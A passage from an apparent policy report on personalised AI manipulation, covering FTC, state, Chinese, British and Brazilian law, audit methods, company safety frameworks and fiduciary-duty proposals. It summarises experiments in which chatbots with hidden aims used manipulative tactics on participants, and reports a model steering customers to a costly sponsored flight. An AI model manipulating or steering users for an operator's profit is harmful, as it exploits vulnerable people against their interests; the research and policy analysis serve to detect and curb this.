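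The case would be harder if the assistant disclosed the commission but still used her exhaustion and debts to choose its wording. The FTC would then probably have to argue that the practice was unfair. Small losses can count as substantial injury if enough people suffer them, so the FTC could add up the $80 a month that each buyer wasted. The company would reply that she could have avoided the loss by looking up other supplements. The FTC could answer with evidence like the book experiment, in which clear labels did little to stop people choosing sponsored books.

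The FTC's ban on unfair practices is hard to apply to companion chatbots that use guilt to keep users from ending a conversation. Under the agency's long-standing policy, emotional distress alone doesn't ordinarily count as the substantial injury that an unfairness claim requires, so the FTC would need evidence of lost money or damaged health.

The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first breach of Section 5. It can order the company to stop and seek fines if the company disobeys. In 2021 the Supreme Court also took away the FTC's quickest way to recover consumers' money, leaving it with slower ones.

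In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and the maker of Character.AI, to supply information about their companion chatbots. It asked how they make money from engagement, how they test for harm to children, and what they do with personal information from conversations. Such orders are not accusations of breaking the law.

The FTC has been more specific about prices. In August 2026, after its inquiry into pricing tools, it proposed a policy on how it would apply Section 5 to personalised pricing. According to Baker McKenzie's *United States FTC proposes enforcement framework for personalized pricing* (2026), where consumers reasonably expect that their data won't affect the price, a company would have to disclose that it had personalised the price, on what basis, and with what types of data. For example, a plumber who charged a customer more because they had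 come from a conversation about burst pipes would have to disclose this.

The commissioners approved the proposal 2–0, but it does not create a binding rule (PPC Land, *Retailers face FTC enforcement over undisclosed personalized pricing*). The FTC concedes that Congress has not given it the power to ban personalised pricing in all circumstances. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, justified the policy by arguing that people who see a listed price expect everyone else to see the same one (Durbin, 2026, *FTC proposal would require retailers to be transparent about personalized pricing*). That reasoning is weaker if two AI agents bargain over a price, since people don't expect everyone who haggles to get the same deal.

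### Congress, the White House and the states

The GUARD Act, a Senate bill introduced in October 2025, would ban AI companions for minors. But in late October 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026) still described Congress as doing little to regulate AI.

The White House has tried to limit state regulation of AI. An executive order from December 2025 created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court, partly on free speech grounds, and threatened to withhold federal money from states with onerous rules. Nelson Mullins' *New York Laws Raise the Bar in Addressing AI Safety* notes that such an order lacks the force of an act of Congress, which could override state laws directly. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to pass an act overriding state AI laws that impose "undue burdens", according to the law firm DLA Piper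 (2026).

The executive order directed officials not to propose overriding state laws that protect children. If Congress followed that approach, state laws on chatbots for children would be more likely to survive than those on pricing or assistants for adults.

### Companion chatbots in California and New York

California and New York have the most developed laws on companion chatbots. The table is based on the texts of California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), New York's 2025 law as reproduced in AGORA's *New York Senate Bill S3008C ("Part U, AI companion models")* (2025), and New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026). Governor Kathy Hochul signed S. 9051--B on 28 October 2026.

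| | California SB 243 | New York, 2025 law | New York, 2026 law |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Since January 2026 | Since November 2025 | From 1 January 2027 |
| What triggers it | A chatbot that gives human-like replies and can meet social needs and sustain a relationship | A system designed to simulate a relationship by remembering users, asking unprompted questions about emotions and holding a continuing personal dialogue | Any generative AI that gives continuing, adaptive replies in conversation |
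| Duties to all users | Disclose that it is an AI if people might be misled; have a protocol for suicide and self-harm | Give notice that it isn't human, at the start and every three hours; have a similar protocol | Check users' ages before offering any of 12 "unsafe" features |
| Extra duties to minors | Reminders every three hours to take a break; measures against sexual content | None | No unsafe features |
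| Who enforces it | Injured users, who can sue for at least $1,000 per violation | Attorney general, up to $15,000 a day | Attorney general, up to $25,000 per violation, plus damages and destruction of unlawfully obtained data |
| What it leaves out | Flattery, memory and advertising | Flattery and advertising; most work and research tools | Adults who pass the age check; some customer-service bots |

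It is unclear whether the 2025 laws cover a general assistant like the woman's. California exempts bots used only for purposes such as customer service or productivity, but people use general assistants for many other things. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* predicts that the status of general-purpose products will remain uncertain. New York's definition is narrower because it covers only systems that do all three things in the table. A company could probably avoid the state's 2025 law by stopping its assistant from asking unprompted questions about feelings.

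Neither 2025 law would do much to protect her even if it applied. The assistant would have to tell her that it was a machine, which she already knew, but it could still recommend the $90 supplement.

New York's 2026 law comes much closer to covering the methods in this case. It forbids features including flattery, emotional appeals and encouraging users to keep conversations secret. It also bars chatbots from using information about a minor's health or other personal matters that the minor revealed more than 12 hours earlier or in a previous session. If a 17-year-old told an assistant about insomnia on Monday, the assistant could not use this to recommend anything in a new conversation on Tuesday.

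That rule would also block helpful uses. An AI tutor might have to forget that a pupil has dyslexia, and an assistant might have to forget that a teenager is allergic to nuts. The law makes no exception for information a minor asks the assistant to remember.

The law exempts chatbots that only provide customer service or information about a business's products, as long as they can't discuss anything else. A shop's chatbot could therefore flatter a teenager into buying something expensive without breaking this law, though general consumer law would still apply.

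Companies may offer the restricted features only to people they have determined are adults, so an adult who avoids the age check should get the same protection as a child, while an adult who passes it gets none from this law. Companies must offer at least one age check that either doesn't need a government ID or keeps the user anonymous, and they must delete the information they collect for the check.

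### How other states have followed

Twelve US states had passed companion chatbot laws by September 2026, according to *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026). Nine of the laws take effect in 2027. All 12 require companies to tell users they are talking to an AI and to respond to signs of suicidal thinking. Ten add duties towards minors, which generally include taking reasonable measures to prevent emotional manipulation and dependency, such as a chatbot discouraging a child from asking adults for help.

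Most of the laws' extra duties apply when a company knows, or has reason to know, that a user is a minor, but Colorado also requires companies to make commercially reasonable efforts to estimate users' ages. Connecticut instead forbids companies from offering minors a companion bot if they could reasonably foresee that the bot is capable of certain harmful interactions. Connecticut's rule may be much stricter than the others, since a capable language model can produce almost any kind of conversation unless its developer prevents it.

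In September 2026, California enacted a law requiring chatbot developers to assess risks to children, show how they tried to remove those risks, and submit to independent audits. Lecher (2026) reported in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media* that the wider package of bills also limits chatbot sessions. Audits could matter more than the older notices because they help outsiders find manipulation that happens in private.

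States can also use general consumer laws, which protect adults. In October 2026 eight states sued OpenAI, alleging that its chatbot had harmed children and deceived adults. The courts have not yet decided whether those claims are true or how far such laws apply to what a chatbot says.

### State laws on personalised pricing

New York was the first state to require companies to disclose personalised prices. Three other states adopted bans in 2026, but only Maryland's has taken effect.

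| State | What it covers | What it requires | Who enforces it | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York | Most businesses, but not regulated financial firms | A notice that an algorithm used the customer's personal data to set the price | Attorney general | Since 10 November 2025 |
| Maryland | Untaxed food from large shops and delivery services | No higher price for one customer based on personal data | Attorney general, after 45 days to fix the problem | Since 1 October 2026 |
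| Connecticut | All retailers and food delivery services | No personalised prices, with many exceptions; other online sellers must disclose increases | Attorney general | From 1 July 2027 |
| New Jersey | Groceries and household goods | No price differences based on personal data, with exceptions | Attorney general and customers, who can sue for triple damages | From 1 August 2027 |

Connecticut revised its law several times in 2026. The July date comes from the latest version, as described in Greenberg Traurig's *Algorithmic Pricing Under Fire*.

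New York's legislature voted in June 2026 to replace the notice with a ban. According to Wilson Sonsini's *New York Legislature Passes Ban on Personalized Pricing* (2026), the governor had until 31 December to act on the bill. It would forbid companies to set personalised prices, or to collect or share personal data for that purpose, with fines of up to $5,000 for a first violation and $20,000 for each later one. It would take effect 180 days after becoming law.

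These laws allow personalised discounts, which can produce the same prices. In the earlier example, four people value a product at $10, $8, $6 and $4. A shop could list it at $10 and send the other three people private coupons worth $2, $4 and $6. Each person would then pay the most they were willing to pay, without the shop raising anyone's price.

How well a law deals with this depends on its exceptions. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *Clean-Up on Aisle Three* (2026), Maryland allows promotional offers and discounts for keeping existing customers. Connecticut allows discounts to attract or keep customers if the shop prominently displays the terms. New Jersey is stricter and requires a shop to publish who qualifies for a discount and offer it uniformly to everyone who does. Banning all personalised discounts would also hurt the person who could afford only $4.

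The FTC's proposal and the four state laws all concern how a seller sets a price, so they wouldn't cover an assistant that steers people between products without changing prices, as in the flight experiment. Laws against deception could still apply if the assistant hid a commission.

### How free speech limits American rules

On 20 November 2026, New York Governor Hochul vetoed a bill that would have required AI services to warn users that AI answers might be wrong. Campbell (2026), in *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings*, reported her concern that the bill might violate free speech protections because it covered artistic work as well as factual answers. Hochul had signed the much stricter bill on minors' chatbots three weeks earlier.

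The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits how far governments can regulate speech, including persuasion. When a law restricts speech because of its content, the government usually has to prove that the law is necessary for a compelling purpose. Courts give advertising less protection than other speech, and they don't protect misleading advertising at all. A rule against hiding a commission should therefore survive a challenge, but a ban on emotionally effective political arguments almost certainly would not, even if the arguments came from an AI that knew the listener's fears.

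Limits on the use of data can also count as limits on speech. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), the US Supreme Court struck down a Vermont law that stopped drug companies from using records of doctors' prescriptions to market medicines to those doctors. Vermont had allowed others to use the same records for other purposes, so the court concluded that the state was burdening marketing because it disliked the message. The drug companies' practice closely resembles a personalised agent's use of a profile to choose a sales pitch. A general privacy law would be more likely to survive a free-speech challenge than a law that restricted only persuasive uses of data.

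Courts are more likely to uphold mandatory notices that state uncontroversial facts. In October 2025 a federal judge in New York for this reason rejected a retail group's First Amendment challenge to the state's pricing notice. The group had argued that the notice made an ordinary practice sound sinister. Laws that set prices or forbid certain ways of calculating them mainly regulate conduct, so they should be easier to defend than restrictions on speech.

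Laws that protect children can also face free speech challenges. The Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors in 2011, because minors have free speech rights too. New York's 2026 law forbids chatbots to give minors "personal opinions", and a company might argue that this stops an AI from telling a 16-year-old that a poem is good. The state could reply that it is regulating how a product simulates a relationship.

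US courts haven't settled whether a chatbot's output is protected speech. In May 2025, early in a lawsuit against Character.AI over a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida declined to treat the chatbot's output as speech. That ruling doesn't bind other courts, and users may have their own right to receive what a chatbot tells them.

### China's bans on emotional manipulation and price discrimination

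China's rules on recommendation algorithms took effect in March 2022, before chatbots became popular. They cover systems that generate content as well as those that rank or recommend it. Companies must let people delete the tags that describe them and switch off personalised recommendations. Companies may not use algorithms to encourage addiction or excessive spending.

The rules also forbid companies from using people's preferences and buying habits to set unreasonably different prices. The Personal Information Protection Law, in force since November 2021, contains a similar ban, with fines of up to 50 million yuan (about $7 million) or 5% of a company's turnover for serious breaches. Since July 2024, companies may not charge customers different prices for the same goods under the same conditions without their knowledge. These bans cover far more products than the American state laws, but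 regulators must decide which price differences are "unreasonable".

China later adopted rules on human-like interactive AI services, which imitate a human personality and interact emotionally with users. The country's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, published a draft in December 2025, and the final version took effect on 15 July 2026. Providers may not use emotional manipulation to lead people into unreasonable decisions, or design their services to make people dependent. They also need separate consent to train models on sensitive personal information from conversations.

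If her assistant counted as an emotional service, the sleepless woman would have a better argument under these rules than under the American companion laws. A regulator could examine how the assistant used her exhaustion to sell the supplement, even though she is an adult. But the rules contain no precise test for emotional manipulation, so the outcome would depend largely on the regulator's judgement.

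Chinese companies must also meet the state's political requirements. Under the recommendation rules, they must promote "mainstream values", so the same body of law that restrains commercial manipulation also helps the government influence what people see.

### Britain and Brazil

Britain has no special law on AI manipulation, but its consumer law has become easier to enforce. Since April 2025, the Competition and Markets Authority has been able to rule that a company has misled or pressured consumers, and fine it up to 10% of worldwide turnover, without going to court. Under the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024, people can count as vulnerable because of their circumstances, as well as their age, health or credulity. This could include someone who is behind on the rent. The EU has only proposed widening its definition in this way.

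A Brazilian law on children's online safety, in force since March 2026, forbids companies from targeting advertising at minors by profiling them or analysing their emotions. The ban on emotional analysis would apply to an assistant that waited for a teenager to sound sad before showing an advertisement, even if it had no stored profile of the teenager.

### Comparing four approaches

Lawmakers have tried four main ways to protect people from personalised manipulation, and many laws combine them.

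| Approach | Examples | What it does well | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | New York's pricing notice; the FTC's proposal | Easy to write and, in the US, to defend in court | People often buy anyway |
| Ban on a technique | China's ban on emotional manipulation; the EU's AI Act | Applies even if the agent has no stored data | Hard to define and prove |
| Limits on data use | New Jersey's grocery law; New York's 12-hour rule | Auditors can check which data a system used | Blocks some helpful uses; generic persuasion still works |
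| Duties towards vulnerable groups | State laws on minors; Britain's consumer law | Focuses on people at greater risk | Companies have to identify them, and others may get less protection |

Disclosure is popular partly because it interferes least with business. Center for American Progress' *5 Ways the FTC Can Protect Americans From AI-Fueled Surveillance Pricing* (2026) argues that the FTC should go further by restricting harmful uses of data and giving consumers more control. The experiments on sponsored advice suggest that notices are not enough. A notice might still discourage a company from personalising prices if the company expected the notice to drive customers away, but the experiments didn't test this.

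Limits on data use work better against personalised pricing than against persuasion. A seller needs information about a person to set a personalised price, so denying the seller that information prevents the practice. But New York's 12-hour rule would not stop an assistant from exploiting a teenager who mentioned being lonely five minutes earlier.

A ban on manipulative techniques would cover that conversation, but regulators would have to distinguish manipulation from sympathy. If an assistant tells someone who is worried about debt, "You could stop worrying tonight," the sentence might introduce free debt advice or a loan at 30% interest. Regulators would not have to judge the sentence if a rule forbade the assistant's owner to profit secretly from the recommendation. Such a rule would not help where the problem comes from training on users' approval.

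Vulnerability due to age is the easiest kind to write into law, but many of the people in the examples are adults whose vulnerability comes and goes. Someone may be easy to exploit for a month after losing a job and then recover. An assistant with a long memory might detect both changes, but a law that relied on this ability would also have to stop the company that owns the assistant from using the same signs to decide whom to sell to.

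## How can manipulation be tested for, and what protects users besides law?

A ban on manipulation works only if someone can detect it. Testers can count the manipulative tactics in an agent's replies, measure whether people change their minds, or check whether people make worse decisions. These tests often give different results, so an agent can pass one and fail another.

### Google DeepMind's test on 10,101 people

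*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test so far, a set of nine studies run at Google DeepMind and covering public policy, finance and health in the United States, the United Kingdom and India. Participants rated a view or preference from 0 to 100 before and after learning more about the subject.

About a third of the participants learned by reading one-sided cards. The others talked to Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal of arguing for one side. Its instructions required particular manipulative tactics with half of these participants and prohibited deception with the other half.

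The researchers also tested whether people would act on their views. In the policy studies, participants could sign a petition and donate part of a bonus. In the finance studies, they could ask to see an adviser and invest a bonus in the mix of funds they had chosen. In the health studies, they chose between two supplements, such as a fast-acting sleep aid that might leave them groggy and a slower, gentler one. They could then ask to see an adviser or give up some of their bonus for a trial supply. The campaign groups, funds and supplements were all fictitious, and the researchers told participants this afterwards.

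| Outcome | Public policy | Finance | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held their first view more strongly | Both AI versions beat the cards | Both beat the cards; the manipulative version did best | The version without tactics did worse than the cards |
| Switched sides | Both beat the cards | Both beat the cards | Only the manipulative version beat the cards |
| Signed a petition or asked for an adviser | Both beat the cards | No difference detected | No difference detected |
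| Gave up or invested bonus money | No difference detected | Both beat the cards | No difference detected |

A language model then searched the policy conversations for eight manipulative tactics, including appeals to fear, appeals to guilt and false urgency. It found at least one tactic in 30.3% of replies when the instructions called for manipulation and in 8.8% when they gave only the goal. Yet replies under the two sets of instructions were about equally persuasive on policy. How often a model uses manipulative tactics is therefore a poor measure of how much it influences people.

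Appeals to fear or guilt even seemed to backfire, as people were less likely to change their beliefs in conversations where the model used them. People were more likely to change their beliefs where the model disparaged other groups. These are only correlations, and the model may have used fear and guilt because someone was already resisting. No tactic was significantly associated with what people did afterwards.

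The study had no group that talked to an honest chatbot, so its results cannot separate the effects of manipulation from those of conversation. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that people in the finance studies may have understood the funds better because they could discuss them. The health cards, which looked like reviews from a focus group, were also unusually persuasive, so the AI seemed less persuasive by comparison.

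Participants in India differed from those in the other two countries in 22 of 24 comparisons. The researchers pooled the experimental conditions for this analysis, so some of the differences may reflect how readily people in each country sign petitions or spend a bonus. Even so, a company that tests its agent only on Americans can't assume the results hold elsewhere.

The studies didn't examine highly personalised manipulation, which the researchers leave to future work. Google DeepMind has published all the materials needed to repeat the studies (King, 2026, *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*), so other researchers could add a group whose chatbot has a profile of each user.

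### Hidden aims with and without psychological tactics

*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) came closer to measuring harm, because each decision in its trial had one good option and three harmful ones. The 233 participants considered hypothetical purchases or emotional problems, such as a conflict with someone. The harmful options included products that people would come to depend on and responses such as self-blame.

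Each person talked to one of three agents. One tried to help, one had a hidden aim of promoting a harmful option, and one had the same aim plus a list of established psychological tactics.

| What happened after the conversation | Helpful agent | Hidden aim | Hidden aim and tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial: switched to a harmful option | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Financial: switched to the best option | 31.7% | 5.3% | 4.4% |
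| Emotional: switched to a harmful option | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
| Emotional: switched to the best option | 28.2% | 11.7% | 13.0% |

The paper's abstract gives slightly different figures for harmful financial switches (35.8% with the helpful agent and 62.3% with the agent that had a hidden aim), but the gap is large in both sets of figures.

The psychological tactics did not increase the harm, and they may have made the agent easier to detect. In the financial group, 28.9% of people who talked to the agent with tactics mentioned signs of a hidden motive without being asked, compared with 13.2% of those who talked to the agent with only a hidden aim. Still, more than three-quarters of people in every group found their agent helpful, so satisfaction scores would again have missed most of the problem.

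Sabour and colleagues' trial tested each agent on only about 39 people per type of decision, and nobody could lose real money. It also excluded people whose health might have made the experiment distressing, so it can't show how the agents would have affected some of the people most at risk.

These results suggest that auditors should examine the goal an operator has given an agent as well as the agent's wording, because a polite agent with a harmful goal can do as much damage as one that uses many manipulative tactics.

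### Can software predict who will be persuaded?

Testing every new model on thousands of people is slow and expensive, so developers would like software that could read a conversation and estimate its effect. In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) tested how well such software works. They had 1,035 people in the United States and Britain ask GPT-4o for everyday advice on topics such as loneliness or investing. The researchers varied whether the model had a profile of the person, whether it had a hidden aim, and whether that aim was harmful or beneficial. Participants rated a related belief from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

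The researchers first applied four existing methods for detecting manipulation or judging persuasion, which produced nine scores for each conversation. Eight had no significant relationship with how far people's beliefs moved. The ninth, a general rating of persuasiveness, had a weak one (a correlation of 0.137). These methods may still be good at recognising manipulative language, which most of them were built to do.

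Shen and colleagues then asked four language models to predict each person's final rating from the conversation and their initial rating. The correlation between predicted and actual changes ranged from 0.38 to 0.46. The best model, GPT-4o, accounted for about 21% of the variation in belief change (0.46² ≈ 0.21). By one common measure, its error was 20 points, compared with about 22 if it had predicted the average change for everyone. Such a tool might help a company choose which conversations to examine, but it couldn't establish whether a particular person had been manipulated.

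Adding personal data about each participant barely helped. When GPT-4o also received their demographics and personality scores, its correlation fell from 0.460 to 0.453. One other model's rose from 0.384 to 0.424. All four models are old by late-2026 standards, and newer ones might make better use of a profile.

Even a perfect prediction of belief change wouldn't measure harm. Someone who becomes less keen on a risky investment has changed their mind too.

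### How an audit with fictitious users works

To find out whether an agent treats some people worse than others, an auditor can invent users who differ in only one respect. To test the sleepless woman's assistant, the auditor could open 400 accounts for invented users with the same age, location and history of poor sleep. Half of them would mention that they were behind on the rent, and the other half that they had just paid it. Later, each would ask the assistant what might help them sleep.

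Language models give different answers to the same question, so the auditor needs many accounts. Suppose the assistant recommends the $90 supplement to 45% of the users who are behind on the rent and 30% of the others. With 200 accounts in each group, the 95% confidence interval for the 15-point gap is about 6 to 24 points. With 20 in each group, it would be about −15 to +45 points, too wide for the auditor to tell which group is more likely to get the recommendation.

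Different recommendations for different users aren't necessarily exploitative, since an honest assistant might recommend the $10 product more often to people who are short of money. The auditor should therefore decide in advance which differences would count as harmful, such as debt making an assistant more likely to recommend an expensive product that works no better.

Researchers already use similar methods on other personalised services. In *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026), language models simulate users with a set gender, age, ethnicity, education, American city and political type. *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* (2026) shows how much practical work such audits take. The researchers gave each account an American language setting and time zone, and routed traffic through 100 residential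 internet addresses. They kept logins to a minimum and, before each round, checked that TikTok hadn't banned any of the accounts.

Memory makes chatbots harder to audit, because a new account has no history for the chatbot to draw on. *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations* (2025) describes several ways to create such a history. The researchers gave models random conversations from a public collection, conversations similar to the question, or short written profiles, such as that of a retired person with eight grandchildren. Real users were hard to recruit, partly because some were reluctant to create or log into chatbot accounts.

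Simulated users may also distort the results. In the Google DeepMind study, Gemini used manipulative tactics more often with simulated people than with real ones. Tests with fictitious users can also detect only the kinds of targeting the auditor thought to look for. An auditor who varied only debt and loneliness would have missed the simulated chatbot that learned to single out users by their favourite colour.

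What an auditor can prove depends mainly on what the company lets them see.

| Access | What it can reveal | What it can't reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary accounts | Whether matched users get different answers | Why they do, or what years of memory would change |
| A test version that accepts invented memories | The effect of one remembered fact | Whether the public version has the same instructions |
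| Operators' instructions, payment records and anonymised logs | Whether commissions line up with recommendations, and how many real users received them | What those users would otherwise have chosen |
| Permission to run randomised trials on consenting users | Whether a commission changes what people buy | Harms that take years to appear |

Some companies have begun to give outsiders deeper access. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced in November 2026 that four organisations, including Apollo Research and METR, would work in a secure environment on OpenAI's premises to evaluate its safeguards, its monitoring systems and the alignment of its models. An audit of how ChatGPT treats people in debt would need similar access to its advertising and shopping systems.

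### Would a company hold back a manipulative model?

Leading AI companies publish frameworks that describe which dangerous abilities would make them delay or restrict a model. Google DeepMind includes manipulation among these abilities. OpenAI dropped it from its framework but has since brought it back in a weaker form.

| Document | How it treats manipulation | Could it hold back a release? |
|---|---|---|
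| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, December 2023 | One of four tracked risks, graded from low to critical | Yes, if the risk stayed above medium after safeguards |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | Left to other policies | No |
| OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, May 2026 | One of four listed risks, but with no defined levels | In principle, but it sets no threshold |
| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, April 2026 | An exploratory threshold | Yes, until the company accepts a case that the model is safe |

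OpenAI used to track persuasion as a risk alongside cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and models acting on their own. In 2025 it stopped, and planned to rely on its rules for model behaviour, restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. Fortune (2025) quoted one critic who called the change a mistake given how persuasive language models were becoming. A safety researcher told the magazine that the change was reasonable, because manipulation is hard to test for before release and less clear-cut than helping someone make a weapon.

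OpenAI's newer framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), sets out how the company meets legal requirements, including the European code of practice. In it, OpenAI calls its approach to harmful manipulation exploratory and prefers monitoring after release to testing models beforehand. Monitoring makes sense for influence campaigns, which may become visible only once they begin. The preference for it is less convincing for bad advice to individuals, since Google DeepMind and Sabour's team both measured a model's effects on people in controlled experiments. OpenAI's definition of harmful manipulation also concentrates on elections and public opinion, so it might not cover a shopping assistant that exploits people in debt.

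OpenAI's policy may change again. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that the company was revising its Preparedness Framework because a model had come close to the critical threshold for cyberattacks.

Google DeepMind (2025) introduced its manipulation threshold in September 2025. Under its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model reaches the threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes settings and so cause severe, large-scale harm. The company must then approve a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, before releasing the model. It may consider whether rival models are equally capable and less well protected. This could weaken the safeguard, because each company could cite the others' models to justify releasing its own.

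These frameworks deal with disasters. A model could stay well below Google DeepMind's threshold and still sell thousands of people the wrong loan.

Companies also publish rules for how their models should treat individual users. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) includes red lines against using its models for targeted or large-scale manipulation. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a new version in October 2026, whose five core values include supporting people's ability to make their own decisions. The new text, as quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), also criticises models that optimise for users' immediate approval.

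Such rules describe how a company wants its models to behave, but the models may not always follow them. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) quotes OpenAI's acknowledgement that its deployed models "do not yet fully reflect" the Model Spec. Anthropic's constitution for Claude bars operators from turning the model against users' basic interests, yet Claude 4.5 Opus sometimes recommended the expensive sponsored flight in the flight experiment.

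### Memory that users can inspect and delete

If the sleepless woman could see that her assistant had recorded her unpaid rent, she could delete the entry. Deleting it would protect her more against an operator that searches stored profiles for people to target than against an agent that learns what it needs during the conversation.

A list of stored facts also leaves out whatever the model infers from them as it writes. *The Personalization Mirage* (2026) gave models three facts about a person and asked for a personalised answer. Each model then had to sort its answer's claims about the person into stated facts, reasonable inferences, stereotypes and inventions. The paper concludes that this self-monitoring is misleading, so a company shouldn't rely on a model's own account of what it assumed.

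It would be more useful to show people which facts shaped an answer and let them ask for another answer without those facts. If the assistant stopped recommending the $90 supplement when it ignored the woman's rent, she would have reason to be suspicious. Current guidance may work against this. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI's new rules tell models to work remembered information into answers silently or naturally where possible, which makes conversation smoother but makes the personalisation harder to notice.

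Nobody appears to have tested whether inspecting or deleting memories makes people harder to manipulate. In the two longest randomised trials described earlier, memory added little to people's attachment, which suggests that deleting it wouldn't weaken that attachment much.

### Keeping personal data away from ranking and advertising

A company could also divide its system into parts with access to different data. One part would hold the user's profile. Another would rank products using only the criteria the user chose for that purchase, such as price and travel time. The assistant could then explain the ranking but not change it.

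In the flight experiment, models recommended the sponsored flight more often to customers whose occupation or other details suggested they were well off. If the part that ranked flights didn't receive a customer's occupation, it couldn't use that detail to treat them differently. But it could still favour the sponsored airline for everybody, so separating the data doesn't prevent steering by commission, which needs a different remedy.

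The separation would also have to cover the current conversation, which even OpenAI's unpersonalised advertisements use and which may be the most revealing information. Some personal data should still influence rankings, so users need a way to allow specific facts to be used. For example, a person with a nut allergy would want the assistant to filter out foods containing nuts.

The case for this design rests on economic theory and common sense. No published experiment seems to have compared otherwise identical assistants with and without this separation.

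### Saying who pays

Labels did little to stop chatbots from steering people towards sponsored books, but a more specific disclosure might do better. An assistant could say, "We earn $60 if you book this flight and nothing if you book the one that costs $700 less." This would tell customers about the conflict of interest and how much it might cost them, but its effect on the advice of AI agents is untested.

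Disclosing a conflict of interest can make human advice worse. In a 2005 experiment, Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore had people estimate the value of a jar of coins with help from advisers, some of whom earned more if the estimates were too high. Advisers who disclosed this incentive exaggerated more, and the people they advised didn't make enough allowance for it. Disclosure may not have this effect on a language model, but it might make the model's operator feel freer to exaggerate.

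### An assistant that works only for the user

A company could remove its assistant's conflict of interest most directly by charging users a subscription and refusing commissions, advertising and payments for ranking. It could also keep the assistant's memory on the user's own device, where the company couldn't search it for likely customers.

When the chatbot in the fund experiment promoted the fund that was better for the customer, many more people chose it. An assistant designed to serve the user could therefore do a lot of good with the same persuasive ability. It could also check recommendations made by others, like the independent tool in the earlier supplement example.

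Telling an existing assistant to serve only the customer isn't enough, because this made some models recommend the expensive flight more often. Charging a subscription also leaves some bad incentives in place, since the company still gains if people become too attached to cancel, and it might still train its model on their approval. Poorer users would be more likely to use an assistant funded by advertisers, even though a bad purchase hurts them more.

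No trial appears to have followed people who used a subscription-funded assistant and an advertising-funded one to see who spent their money better.

### The proposal for a duty of loyalty

Some legal scholars would make this kind of loyalty compulsory. Lawyers and doctors are fiduciaries, meaning the law requires them to put clients' or patients' interests ahead of their own within the relationship. They have this duty because they have expert knowledge, learn people's secrets and give advice that most people can't check. An assistant that someone has confided in for six months has much the same advantages over that person.

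Jack Balkin, a law professor at Yale, developed the idea of "information fiduciaries" in a 2016 article. He argued that online companies that invite people's trust and collect their data should owe them duties of care, confidentiality and loyalty. The companies could still make money from advertising, but they couldn't use people's data to betray that trust. Balkin also saw this as an answer to free speech objections in the United States. The law already limits what lawyers may do with their clients' secrets, and courts don't treat this as censorship.

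Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog proposed a stricter version in *A Duty of Loyalty for Privacy Law* (2021). Companies would have to act in the best interests of people who expose their data and online experiences to them, and the duty would grow with the exposure. A company whose assistant had data on someone's debts, insomnia and loneliness would therefore owe that person more than a shop that had only their delivery address. Legislators would add specific rules for activities such as personalisation and persuasion.

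Lina Khan, who later chaired the FTC, and David Pozen criticised Balkin's proposal in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019). They pointed out that directors already owe a duty to their company and its shareholders. If the company makes its money by exploiting users' data, its directors can't also be loyal to users. Doctors have financial interests too, but their income doesn't normally depend on selling access to their patients. Khan and Pozen argued that a strict duty would rule out the business model of companies such as Facebook, while a loose one would change little and make those companies look respectable. They also feared that the proposal would distract lawmakers from breaking up or restructuring companies with too much market power.

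Balkin replied in 2020 that directors have no duty to make profits by breaking the law. If the law required loyalty to users, shareholders would have to accept lower profits, just as they accept the cost of safety rules. He also saw no reason why governments couldn't impose the duty and enforce competition law at the same time. These are good answers to the objections about shareholders and distraction. The objection about vagueness is harder to answer. Richards and Hartzog's specific rules would resolve it only if legislators write them.

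Evidence from human advisers suggests that such duties help but don't remove the influence of money. Vivek Bhattacharya, Gastón Illanes and Manisha Padi studied American sales of annuities, contracts that turn savings into a later income. They found that buyers' risk-adjusted returns were about a quarter of a percentage point higher where state law made brokers fiduciaries. But DeJong and colleagues found in 2016 that American doctors who had accepted even one meal from a drug company tended to prescribe more of the drug it was promoting, though the study couldn't prove that the meals were the cause.

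It is also unclear what loyalty requires when people's wishes conflict with their interests. If the sleepless woman wants to hear that wine helps her sleep, a loyal assistant should probably tell her that it doesn't, as a doctor would. Politics has no similar standard for deciding which opinions are in her interests. A duty of loyalty could forbid an assistant to promote a party for money, but it couldn't settle which political arguments the assistant should make.

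### Applying the duty to the sponsored flight

Suppose a customer tells a booking site's assistant that she is a surgeon and asks for a flight. The assistant recommends one that costs $1,300 and earns the site a commission, even though it offers her nothing more than another available flight that costs $600.

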